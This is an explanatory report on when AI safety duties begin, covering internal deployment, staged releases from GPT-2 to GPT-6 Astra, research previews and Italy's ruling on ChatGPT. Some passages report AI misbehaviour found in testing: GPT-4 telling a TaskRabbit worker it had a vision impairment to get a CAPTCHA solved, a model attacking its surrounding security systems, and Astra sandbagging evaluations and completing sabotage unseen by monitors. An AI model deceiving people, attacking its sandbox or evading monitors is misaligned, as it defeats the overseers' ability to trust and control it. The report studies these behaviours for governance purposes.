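# From Research Model to Product: When Safety Obligations for AI Systems Begin

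## What changes when a research model becomes a product?

An AI model is physically a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. A developer sets the weights by training the model, which then usually exists for weeks or months before the public can use it. During that time, the developer tests and adjusts the model and often has its own staff work with it. Under laws, company policies and professional norms, a duty to test, report or protect may begin when training passes a certain amount of computing, when employees start to rely on the model, or when the first customer gets access. The event that starts a duty is called its trigger, and the choice of trigger can move the start by most of a year.

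The dispute is mostly about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Legislators often define them by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because a developer can count those long before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

### The phases of a model's life

Training comes in two parts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, or fine-tuning, the developer shapes that raw predictor into something people can use. For GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, this meant reinforcement learning from human feedback: people judge outputs, and an algorithm shifts the weights toward the kind they prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes both steps. (A system card is the document a developer publishes about a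 model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release. Some developers say model card.)

The research phase runs from the start of training until someone, inside or outside the developer, first uses the model for real work. During this phase, "the model" can refer to any of several versions, because developers save snapshots during training and keep variants of the result, including a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards and complies with nearly any request.

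Testing begins in the research phase and continues after it. It includes automated question sets and red teaming, in which people deliberately attack the model to find its flaws. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training, and eventually engaged more than 50. Outside testers of recent models have had much less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the dates from system cards and testers' reports. The evaluation group METR had two weeks with one OpenAI model in November 2025, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Developers count this access as testing, not release, although the testers are outside the company.

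In internal deployment, only the model's developer uses it for real work. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, describes uses that range from light help with office tasks to handing whole pieces of work over to the model, and notes that a developer may keep a model to itself permanently. External deployment, or release, means making the model available to anyone outside the developer. A limited release gives access to a chosen group of users under conditions, while a general release gives access to the public. A staged release is a planned series of releases that widen access or raise capability step by step, with time in between to study the effects.

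The dates of the middle phases are unusually clear for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic. According to its *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested very strong abilities, and Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely. Internal use began on February 24, 2026. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7, Anthropic gave a small number of partner organizations access for defensive security work, and it never put the model on general sale.

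Some developers go a step further and publish a model's weights. Anyone can then download the file, run it on their own machines and retrain it, including to remove safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer that only sells access over the internet can still withdraw that access, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it suspended access to two newly launched models and later restored it.

### The same weights under different conditions

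Anthropic launched the two suspended models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, together on June 9, 2026. They have identical weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Fable 5 is the public version and has additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and goes only to vetted partners. The safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that under 5% of sessions involve any such switch.

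Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of writing software exploits, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because Opus 4.8 answers in its place. So a statement like "this model can attack computer networks" may be true of one product and false of another built on the same underlying model. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the split continued in September with a public Fable 5.1 and a restricted Mythos 5.1.

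Wider access can also create risks without any change to the model's weights. Anthropic judged the danger of harmful behavior by the model itself to be very low in both configurations, but noted that general release had opened new pathways to harm. Its updated analysis considered two that depend on outside users, in which the model could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments.

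Tools matter as much as safeguards. An outside customer typically uses a model through a metered, logged connection with narrow permissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the developer's own staff may run the helpful-only version and let it read the company's private code and launch training runs. On this account, the riskiest configuration of a model can be one used only inside the company.

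A model can also be in several phases at once. When GPT-4 launched, paying ChatGPT subscribers could use it immediately, while software developers had to join a waitlist. One partner company got access to the model's ability to read images. OpenAI called that feature a research preview, a label AI developers give to systems they offer to outside users but describe as experimental or unfinished. A rule that takes effect "when the model is released" has to specify which of these counts as release.

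The weights can also change between phases. OpenAI's testers worked with an early version of GPT-4, which the company continued to fine-tune before launch. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether earlier versions could copy themselves and acquire resources unaided, and found them ineffective at this. It never had access to the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills, and OpenAI acknowledged that judging the launched model reliably would require further tests.

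### Three sources of obligation, and who enforces them

Law is the source of safety obligations that outside bodies enforce. These are regulators and courts, mainly the European Commission for general-purpose models in the EU, and state attorneys general for the frontier AI laws of California and New York. When legal obligations begin depends largely on a few terms. In EU law, "placing on the market" means first making a product available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use, to a user or for the provider's own use, for its intended purpose. The words "own use" might bring internal deployment under the EU's AI Act, though Pistillo treats the question as open. Many laws also contain a research exemption, which frees research activity from duties that apply to products or commercial use.

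Regulators cannot enforce rules on a system they don't know about. They can learn about a released model from user complaints, press coverage and independent research. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use produces no such evidence, so regulators cannot independently determine which systems a company is running or what those systems can do. Even a law that covers internal deployment therefore depends heavily on what the company chooses, or is required, to report.

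Most leading developers set out their own commitments in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leaves decisions about safeguards to people within the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Some of the promised safeguards are due before deployment and others earlier, during development.

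Law and voluntary policy can cover the same model on different terms. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It kept its older framework for practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI explains that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently and that only the legal one depends on fixed amounts of training compute.

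Professional norms have the weakest enforcement. They are the practices that researchers, customers and journalists expect of a serious developer, and developers who ignore them face criticism and lost trust. The system card began as one of these norms, a documentation habit that OpenAI adopted from earlier research on describing models. Governments sometimes write norms down without making them binding. For example, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists nine practices for frontier developers. Another widely shared norm is to layer safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining protections in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one failure does less damage.

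Outsiders often find it hard to tell which source a given act comes from. For the first time, Anthropic published a full system card for a model, Mythos Preview, without putting it on general sale. It stated that its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model. An observer who knew only that the model was withheld could easily have assumed that the framework required it.

### Development first, deployment second

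Much AI regulation borrows its timing from the regulation of ordinary products. An unsold kettle does no work for its maker and cannot scald a customer. The maker finishes the design before selling the kettle, and the design does not change afterwards. Checking kettles at the point of sale therefore costs little and prevents most of the harm they could do. Kwon and Casper identify the assumptions that AI rules have inherited from this approach: development and deployment happen at separate times, risk comes from use outside the company, and duties begin when the product enters the market.

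GPT-4 did not fit this picture well. It finished training in August 2022 and was released to the public in March 2023, and OpenAI spent six months of that interval on safety research, risk assessment and revision. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the launch announcement, disclosed that the company had also been using the model internally for support, sales, content moderation and programming, but did not give a starting date. An outsider therefore cannot tell when, before the release, research ended and internal deployment began.

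Development and deployment overlapped, too. OpenAI ran adversarial tests on the launch version as late as March 10, four days before release, when earlier versions had been in-house for months. Staff also used GPT-4 to help people evaluate AI outputs, which is part of developing AI systems.

GPT-4 also affected people outside the company before anyone could buy it, through its use in customer support and content moderation. In one of the Alignment Research Center's tests, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. Nothing suggests that any of this caused serious harm, and GPT-4 was weak by present standards, but a duty that began at market entry would have begun after all of it.

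The stakes of internal use have since grown. By early 2026, AI wrote roughly 90% of Anthropic's internal code, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was meant to guard against damage to the company's own infrastructure, which can happen without any outside users. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing limited internal access to a model after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. In August, it announced stricter isolation for research computing that runs model-written code.

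The inherited assumption is partly right. Employees are few and known to the company, while a general release gives access to more strangers than any developer can screen by hand, some of them malicious. The risk of misuse by outsiders therefore jumps at release. But the assumption is a poor guide to harms from what the model does inside the company or what staff do with it. Regulators also have precedents for oversight that doesn't depend on market entry. Drug companies in the United States submit trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins, and nuclear plants have government inspectors on site.

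### Model M, a running example

A hypothetical case makes the competing triggers easier to compare. Model M's developer has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and training the model takes more than 10^26 operations. Some frontier AI laws use these figures as thresholds.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | The developer trains Model M | Research phase |
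| May | The developer's own engineers start using it for their work | Internal deployment |
| July | 50 vetted firms get access | Limited release |
| September | The public can buy access | General release |

A duty tied to computing would begin between January and April, when the number of operations passes the legal threshold, and only the developer would see this happen. A duty tied to internal use would begin in May, and one tied to any external deployment in July. If the duty began only at general sale, the engineers would already have worked with Model M for four months, and the 50 firms for two.

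## How have developers released models in stages, and what did it achieve?

Model M's developer gives 50 firms access two months before the public gets it. This interval is useful if someone studies what the first users do and the developer can still change its plans afterwards. In the best-known early attempt, OpenAI released four sizes of its language model GPT-2 over nine months in 2019 and explained its reasoning along the way.

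### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given an opening line, it could continue for a page or more in passable prose, but its output was erratic. OpenAI needed a few tries to get a good sample, judged only about half the samples reasonable even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and noted that the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

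OpenAI published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as misleading news articles, impersonations and spam. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It did not expect to stop determined researchers from building their own copies, but it hoped to limit how many organizations could publish such a model at first and to give the field time to discuss what to do.

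In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In a May update, it introduced the term "staged release" and a plan to share the larger versions early with selected researchers.

| 2019 | Parameters in the published version | What OpenAI reported at that step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Possible misuses, listed from first principles |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this good |
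| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The May update also listed what OpenAI weighed before releasing a larger version, including how easily people could get coherent text out of each version, how much human help that took, how soon others would publish something similar, and any signs of use "in the wild". In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan. It did not specify how much misuse would be enough.

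### What the studies found

Four universities and institutes studied the models between releases. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed the text. In one group, 72% of participants judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI reported in November that, in a later comparison on a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The company treated the small final increase of 0.19 points as a reason to release the full model.

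The timing weakens this as an example of learning between stages. The larger jump, 0.65 points, came between the second and third versions, and the Cornell team ran its survey on the third version in September, after OpenAI had published it. The researchers wanted to know what a competent propagandist could do, so they discarded samples with grammatical slips, factual errors or a wandering topic and kept the most convincing ones from each model. Because the survey compared only these selected articles, it gives little evidence of how many bad drafts a person had to reject, and a bigger model may save a propagandist a lot of that work.

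Detection was the other main subject. OpenAI fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish GPT-2's output from human-written web pages, and the resulting detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI thought this was too low for a detector working alone, and had earlier estimated that a usable one would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them synthetic, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 human ones, so about five in six of the posts it flags are human. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 synthetic posts and wrongly flag 990 human ones.

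OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, but that detectors trained on such text were more reliable. One stated purpose of the final release, which made the full model available, was to help outsiders build better detectors. OpenAI also published its own detector, though it conceded that this would help people evade it.

Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and got a working propaganda generator for each. The model could therefore be useful to extremists, but the experiment did not show whether any wanted to use it. By November, OpenAI had seen some online discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

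### Outsiders copied the model

Between the third and fourth releases of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience with language models published a full-size replica, including its weights. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing in *OpenGPT-2*, and Google supplied the computing. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. On most datasets, the replica predicted text about as well as GPT-2. The students argued that anyone seriously interested could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to recognize text that such models generate.

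Connor Leahy, an undergraduate, had less success training a model of the same size on at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used. Leahy's *Addendum* compares the model with GPT-2 on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Leahy's model scored 43.79 and GPT-2 scored 18.67. Leahy doubted that the model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, but decided not to publish it, partly because someone might have used it as a shortcut to a stronger model.

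The two attempts suggest that withholding the weights stopped casual imitators for a while, but not two capable students with free computing. By November, models larger than GPT-2 were already public. OpenAI still went through with its last stage, it said, to give the field a complete test case. The barrier to replication has since almost disappeared, and Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the cost of training a comparable model at around $20.

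### Publicity, or bad science?

Many researchers thought the whole exercise was overblown. The Next Web, a technology news site, collected their complaints within days of the announcement. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo, and the researcher Matt Gardner objected that reporters had seen the large model but, as far as Gardner knew, no researchers had. Yann LeCun joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. In the resulting headlines, the public read that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release. OpenAI's representatives replied that they were unsure whether this particular model was dangerous, and were worried about text generators in general. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, said that part of the aim was to have the argument in public and work out who should assess such risks,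 and how.

The scientific complaint is easier to check than the complaint about motive. Without the training data or code, outsiders could not verify OpenAI's results directly. Gokaslan and colleagues could not tell whether they had filtered their data the way OpenAI had, and several attempts to get details from GPT-2's makers failed. Leahy blamed missing details for the differences in setup. But people also built substitutes because of the secrecy. The Brown students' dataset was still getting nearly 500,000 downloads a month four years later, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

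Others thought caution was reasonable. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai argued for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), mainly because nobody had yet made a careful case for it, but he did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have published.

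### What one case without a comparison can show

Little misuse of GPT-2 came to light. Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps the model wasn't good enough to be worth abusing. Misuse could also have gone unnoticed, which is fairly likely because detectors are poor and spammers don't disclose their methods. Nobody released an equally good model all at once in February 2019, so there is no direct comparison. The Brown replica, a full-size copy available from August, offers a weak substitute. OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse in November. Although a few months is a short test, this counts a little against the idea that withholding the weights prevented harm.

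The documented benefits are more modest. Researchers got early access to the larger models and used it to measure how credible and detectable the models' output was. The Grover team and Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, also adopted staged release. This mattered because staged release depends on coordination, as Shevlane argues in *Artefacts of Intelligence*. A delay by one laboratory helps only until another publishes an equivalent model.

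OpenAI and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, later disagreed about the lesson of GPT-2's release. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that OpenAI had come to describe its handling of GPT-2 as outsized caution, based on a belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that this belief played no part in the decision. The 2019 announcement supports him on the motive, since it discusses spam, impersonation and fake news and doesn't mention a leap. He also objected to the burden of proof that OpenAI's new account implied, under which a company keeps releasing models until someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. GPT-2's quiet reception can't settle whether that is a good rule, because a precaution can be sensible even when the feared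 harm does not arrive. Clark has since conceded that it is much easier to foresee a risk than to predict when it will come.

### From publishing weights to selling access

OpenAI changed its method with GPT-3 in 2020, keeping the weights on its own servers and letting selected developers send text to the model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that one program uses to request work from another. Few outsiders could have run a model with 175 billion parameters anyway, and OpenAI wanted revenue. But the company also gave the safety reason that it could not predict every use, and an API would let it cut off a customer who turned out to be doing harm. It reviewed customers' applications before they went live, and dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

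OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by publishing a series of different models, each of which then stayed public permanently. With GPT-3, it instead gave access to one group of customers after another and kept the model itself in-house. Every request passed through OpenAI's computers, so staff could see patterns of use that they could not have seen if customers had downloaded the model.

Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, ordered the release options from closed to open in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The scale starts with the fully closed model, which nobody outside the developer can use. It then moves through gradual or staged release, hosted access on the developer's own website, API access, and downloadable weights, and ends with the fully open model, whose training data and code are published too. More open releases let outsiders check more of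 the developer's work but give the developer less control over misuse. Staged release fits a little awkwardly on this scale, because it describes a path through the other positions over time.

Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. A leak can end a staged release before researchers have had that long. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. The weights of Meta's LLaMA, licensed for research only, leaked the following year.

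### Claude Mythos Preview: defenders first

By 2026, the feared misuse had shifted from fake news to hacking. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive work, so that they could repair software before attackers had a comparable tool. Arametis' *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026), a blog post, described the partners as 52 vetted operators of critical infrastructure. It contrasted this with GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, whose access program it said was meant for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

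Nine weeks after the first partners got access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched its successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The launch gave the public a strong general model but limited the hacking capabilities to vetted users.

A release like this can show a developer how many flaws the model finds in real systems, how fast maintainers can fix them, and where the model wastes their time. It is a poor way to learn about misuse, because Anthropic picked the partners it trusted, and their good behavior is weak evidence of how other users would behave.

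When a developer chooses which partners get early access, those who publish unflattering results may fear losing it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) identified this problem in earlier staged releases and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets access. Anthropic itself chose the partners for Mythos Preview.

### GPT-6 Astra: conditions for a "Critical" model

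Anthropic had chosen to hold back Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI applied conditions from its own safety framework to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, announced that the model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

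Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI then tested it on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. Astra did far better than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host computer.

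OpenAI set conditions for two routes to severe harm, and they applied during development as well as before release:

- **Malicious users.** Safeguards must robustly prevent people from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to attack hardened targets from start to finish.
- **The model's own actions.** OpenAI must hold the model to a very high standard of alignment, meaning that it stays within what people have authorized. As a second layer of defense, safeguards must quickly detect and contain any harmful action that it takes anyway.

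To meet these conditions, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and paused some training. On the first condition, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for Sol. Roughly one in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI added classifiers outside the model and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. For the second condition, it gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

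These are large improvements, but *Path to Astra* doesn't give a pass mark. OpenAI judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and an outsider can't tell from the document whether a refusal rate of 80% would have been enough or 95% too low.

The release began on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak program for cyber defense would get access first, with paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers to follow "in the coming days". The most advanced cyber capabilities followed a slower schedule, going first to a small group of testers and then to a wider set of defenders. For the ordinary product, the gap between the first outside users and the paying public was days, far shorter than the weeks or months that Solaiman thought serious study required. OpenAI had done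 most of its learning before the first stage and was relying on monitoring for the rest.

That monitoring covers all outside use in which Astra operates tools, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and automated checks read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. *Path to Astra* adds that the system can stop a task midway. But the overview reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found these failures mostly when it had told the model to hide, and saw less rule-breaking from Astra overall. Still, monitoring had become less dependable at a time when OpenAI was relying on it more after release.

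Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had raised a related doubt in 2025. In Nolan's article, he argues that learning from one release to the next works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. Astra was a large jump in the capability that worried OpenAI, so experience with Sol was a limited guide to it.

### What a developer can take back

| Model | What changed between stages | Time from first outside access to broad access | What the developer could reverse |
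|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Size of the published model | Nine months | Nothing already published |
| GPT-3 | Who could use the API | About 17 months | Any customer's access |
| Mythos Preview and successors | Who had access, then which safeguards applied | Nine weeks, to a public version with safeguards | Access and safeguard settings |
| GPT-6 Astra | Order of customers, and access to advanced cyber skills | Days, for the ordinary product | Access and safeguard settings |

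OpenAI released GPT-2 slowly, but it could not take back a version once it was out. If something had gone wrong in September, OpenAI could only have stopped at the 774-million-parameter version, which would have stayed in circulation.

A developer can't recall published weights, because they are a file that people can copy. The largest version of GPT-2 takes up about six gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, which fits on a memory stick. Each copy is as good as the original and runs without contacting the developer. The developer can delete its download page and change the license, but it has no list of who holds copies and no way to send them a correction. The file also doesn't include the classifiers that a hosted service puts around a model. Because the developer never sees the requests, it loses most of its ability to learn how people use the model. OpenAI had to look for misuse of GPT-2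 by monitoring what people said online.

A developer has far more control over a model it hosts. It can cut off one customer, tighten a classifier for everyone or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did for a time with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The developer keeps this control only as long as the weights stay secret, which is one reason OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of Astra. Withdrawing a model prevents only future use. If a customer has already used Astra to build an exploit, the exploit will keep working until someone fixes the software it attacks.

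## What does calling a system a "research preview" change?

A developer who calls a hosted model a research preview is warning users that it may change or be withdrawn and that they rely on its output at their own risk. The developer is also asking for feedback. "Experiment", "demo" and "beta" serve much the same purpose. The developer has still released the system, and some people will use it for real work.

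ChatGPT's launch notice, preserved in Scrapbox's *ChatGPT*, a page of user notes, is typical. OpenAI called the chatbot a "free research preview", warned of incorrect, misleading or offensive answers, and said it was "not intended to give advice". It also told users that its trainers might read their conversations.

Outsiders can partly check whether the label "research preview" fits. A developer that wants feedback should act on what it hears, and it shouldn't sell the system as a tool for people's work if it doesn't want them to rely on it.

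### Galactica: three days online

On November 15, 2022, Meta unveiled Galactica, a family of language models for science, and encouraged everyone to try a public demo (Slashdot, *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*). Meta wanted to build "a single neural network for powering scientific tasks", according to Galactica's technical paper (quoted in Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025, *Galactica's dis-assemblage*). The tasks included summarizing publications and annotating proteins. Users often got what *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) calls "alarmingly plausible nonsense".

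Meta's team took the demo down within three days and thanked people for the feedback. Stopping after a clear result is roughly how a developer should run an experiment, but Meta had closed only the website. In a statement reprinted in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team said it was keeping the models available to researchers who wanted to reproduce the results. Snoswell and Burgess noted that anyone could still get the model's code. In the model card, *galactica 120b* (2022), Meta AI names researchers as the main intended users but expects the models to be useful to developers as well.

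Closing the website therefore cut off casual visitors, while people with the skill and hardware to run a model kept their access. That makes sense if the worry is that readers will mistake invented science for real science, but it does little to stop someone who wants to produce fake science on purpose.

### ChatGPT and Bard: experiments open to millions

OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks after Galactica. It said the purpose was "to get users' feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses", and made the chatbot free during the research preview. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported that OpenAI described the release as the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems. Other companies were more cautious with similar chatbots. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported that DeepMind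 had decided against releasing Sparrow for safety reasons, while Google was offering LaMDA only in a test environment.

ChatGPT soon had more users than a study of user feedback would need. Analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. On February 1, nine weeks after launch, OpenAI introduced a paid version, ChatGPT Plus. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Italian data protection authority's decision on ChatGPT, reports OpenAI's later explanation that heavy use kept crashing the free service. That may well be true, but it also suggests that many people already depended on ChatGPT enough to pay for steadier access.

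Google called its chatbot, Bard, an experiment when it opened it to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain in March 2023. It dropped the waiting list in May and made Bard available in most of the world, but did not launch it in the EU until July. In June, Ireland's data protection authority had objected that Google had not shown it an assessment of the privacy risks, which Google still needed to provide even though it called Bard an experiment.

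### Previews with a price

By 2025, AI companies were charging for some research previews from the first day. In January, OpenAI launched Operator, an AI agent that used a web browser for the user, as a research preview for American subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Operator could order groceries or book a restaurant table on live websites. In February, OpenAI released the language model GPT-4.5, also as a research preview. Subscribers to the same plan could use it in ChatGPT, and software developers could pay to use it through the API.

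OpenAI published a system card for each of these research previews at launch, so the label did not delay documentation in these cases. The label also gave businesses building on GPT-4.5 an implied warning that the model was provisional, and OpenAI removed it from the API in July, less than five months after releasing it. Still, someone who pays $200 a month for an assistant is a customer, even if the developer also learns from the assistant's failures.

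### LLaMA: a research-only license after a leak

A developer can also write the research condition into a license. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and licensed it for noncommercial use only. It gave the weights only to applicants it approved case by case, mostly researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories. About a week later, someone posted the weights as a torrent. Users download torrents directly from one another, so there was no central copy to delete.

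Meta could hold approved researchers to the conditions of its license, but people who took the file from the torrent had not agreed to any. Meta had only copyright law to use against them, and it did use a copyright notice to get a download tool removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, because an algorithm sets their values. Meta also has to find whoever has a copy before it can enforce anything.

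After the leak, the license could still deter businesses from selling products built on LLaMA, because they could be identified and had something to lose in court. Stanford researchers who built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA that March also passed the ban on commercial use on to their own users. The license therefore mainly restrained people who were already inclined to follow rules, and did little to stop anonymous users with worse intentions.

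In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a newly trained successor to LLaMA, under a license that allowed commercial use. The license still banned some uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Meta can enforce the size condition fairly easily, because very few companies are that big and they are well known. A ban on writing malware with Llama 2 is hard to enforce, as LLaMA's research condition was, because Meta can't see how people use their copies.

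### How Italy's regulator treated the label

On March 20, 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers, about 440 of them in Italy. Ten days later, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, OpenAI restored ChatGPT there at the end of April after meeting several conditions, including a clearer privacy notice, a way to object to the use of one's data in training, and an age check.

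The authority then opened a full case under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR requires a company to identify a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, before it processes personal data. OpenAI could not show that it had done this for ChatGPT's training data by the launch date.

As part of its defense, OpenAI argued that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, an interface through which people could interact with its research, and had never planned a major consumer service. In its view, the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and were using it as a service. If so, OpenAI's duties began because of what its users did, and nobody could identify the date.

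Garante Privacy rejected this. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people inside it, and making an offer is something the provider does. OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use chatbot online for the whole world, so the law applied from the day of release, November 30, 2022. The authority also noted that OpenAI and its outside lawyers started work on the missing assessment on January 11, about six weeks after release, and completed a first draft on February 24, when the paid version was already on sale.

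OpenAI's surprise at ChatGPT's success did not excuse it either. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy by March 2023, and the authority held that a company must comply before it processes personal data, however many people use its product. The authority treated OpenAI's decision to wait for success before complying as evidence of negligence, and dismissed the argument that OpenAI was a small research organization with limited resources.

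The authority gave little weight to OpenAI's warnings to users. It found that pop-up messages could not replace a proper privacy notice. OpenAI had also cited more than 170 posts, papers and other publications as proof of its openness. The authority saw no reason why ordinary people would have read them, and noted that this argument was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it had been a specialized laboratory surprised by public attention. It also cited a task force of European regulators on false answers, which thought users would probably take ChatGPT's output as accurate. On this view, warning people that the system is unreliable helps them but does not release the company from its duty to keep personal data accurate.

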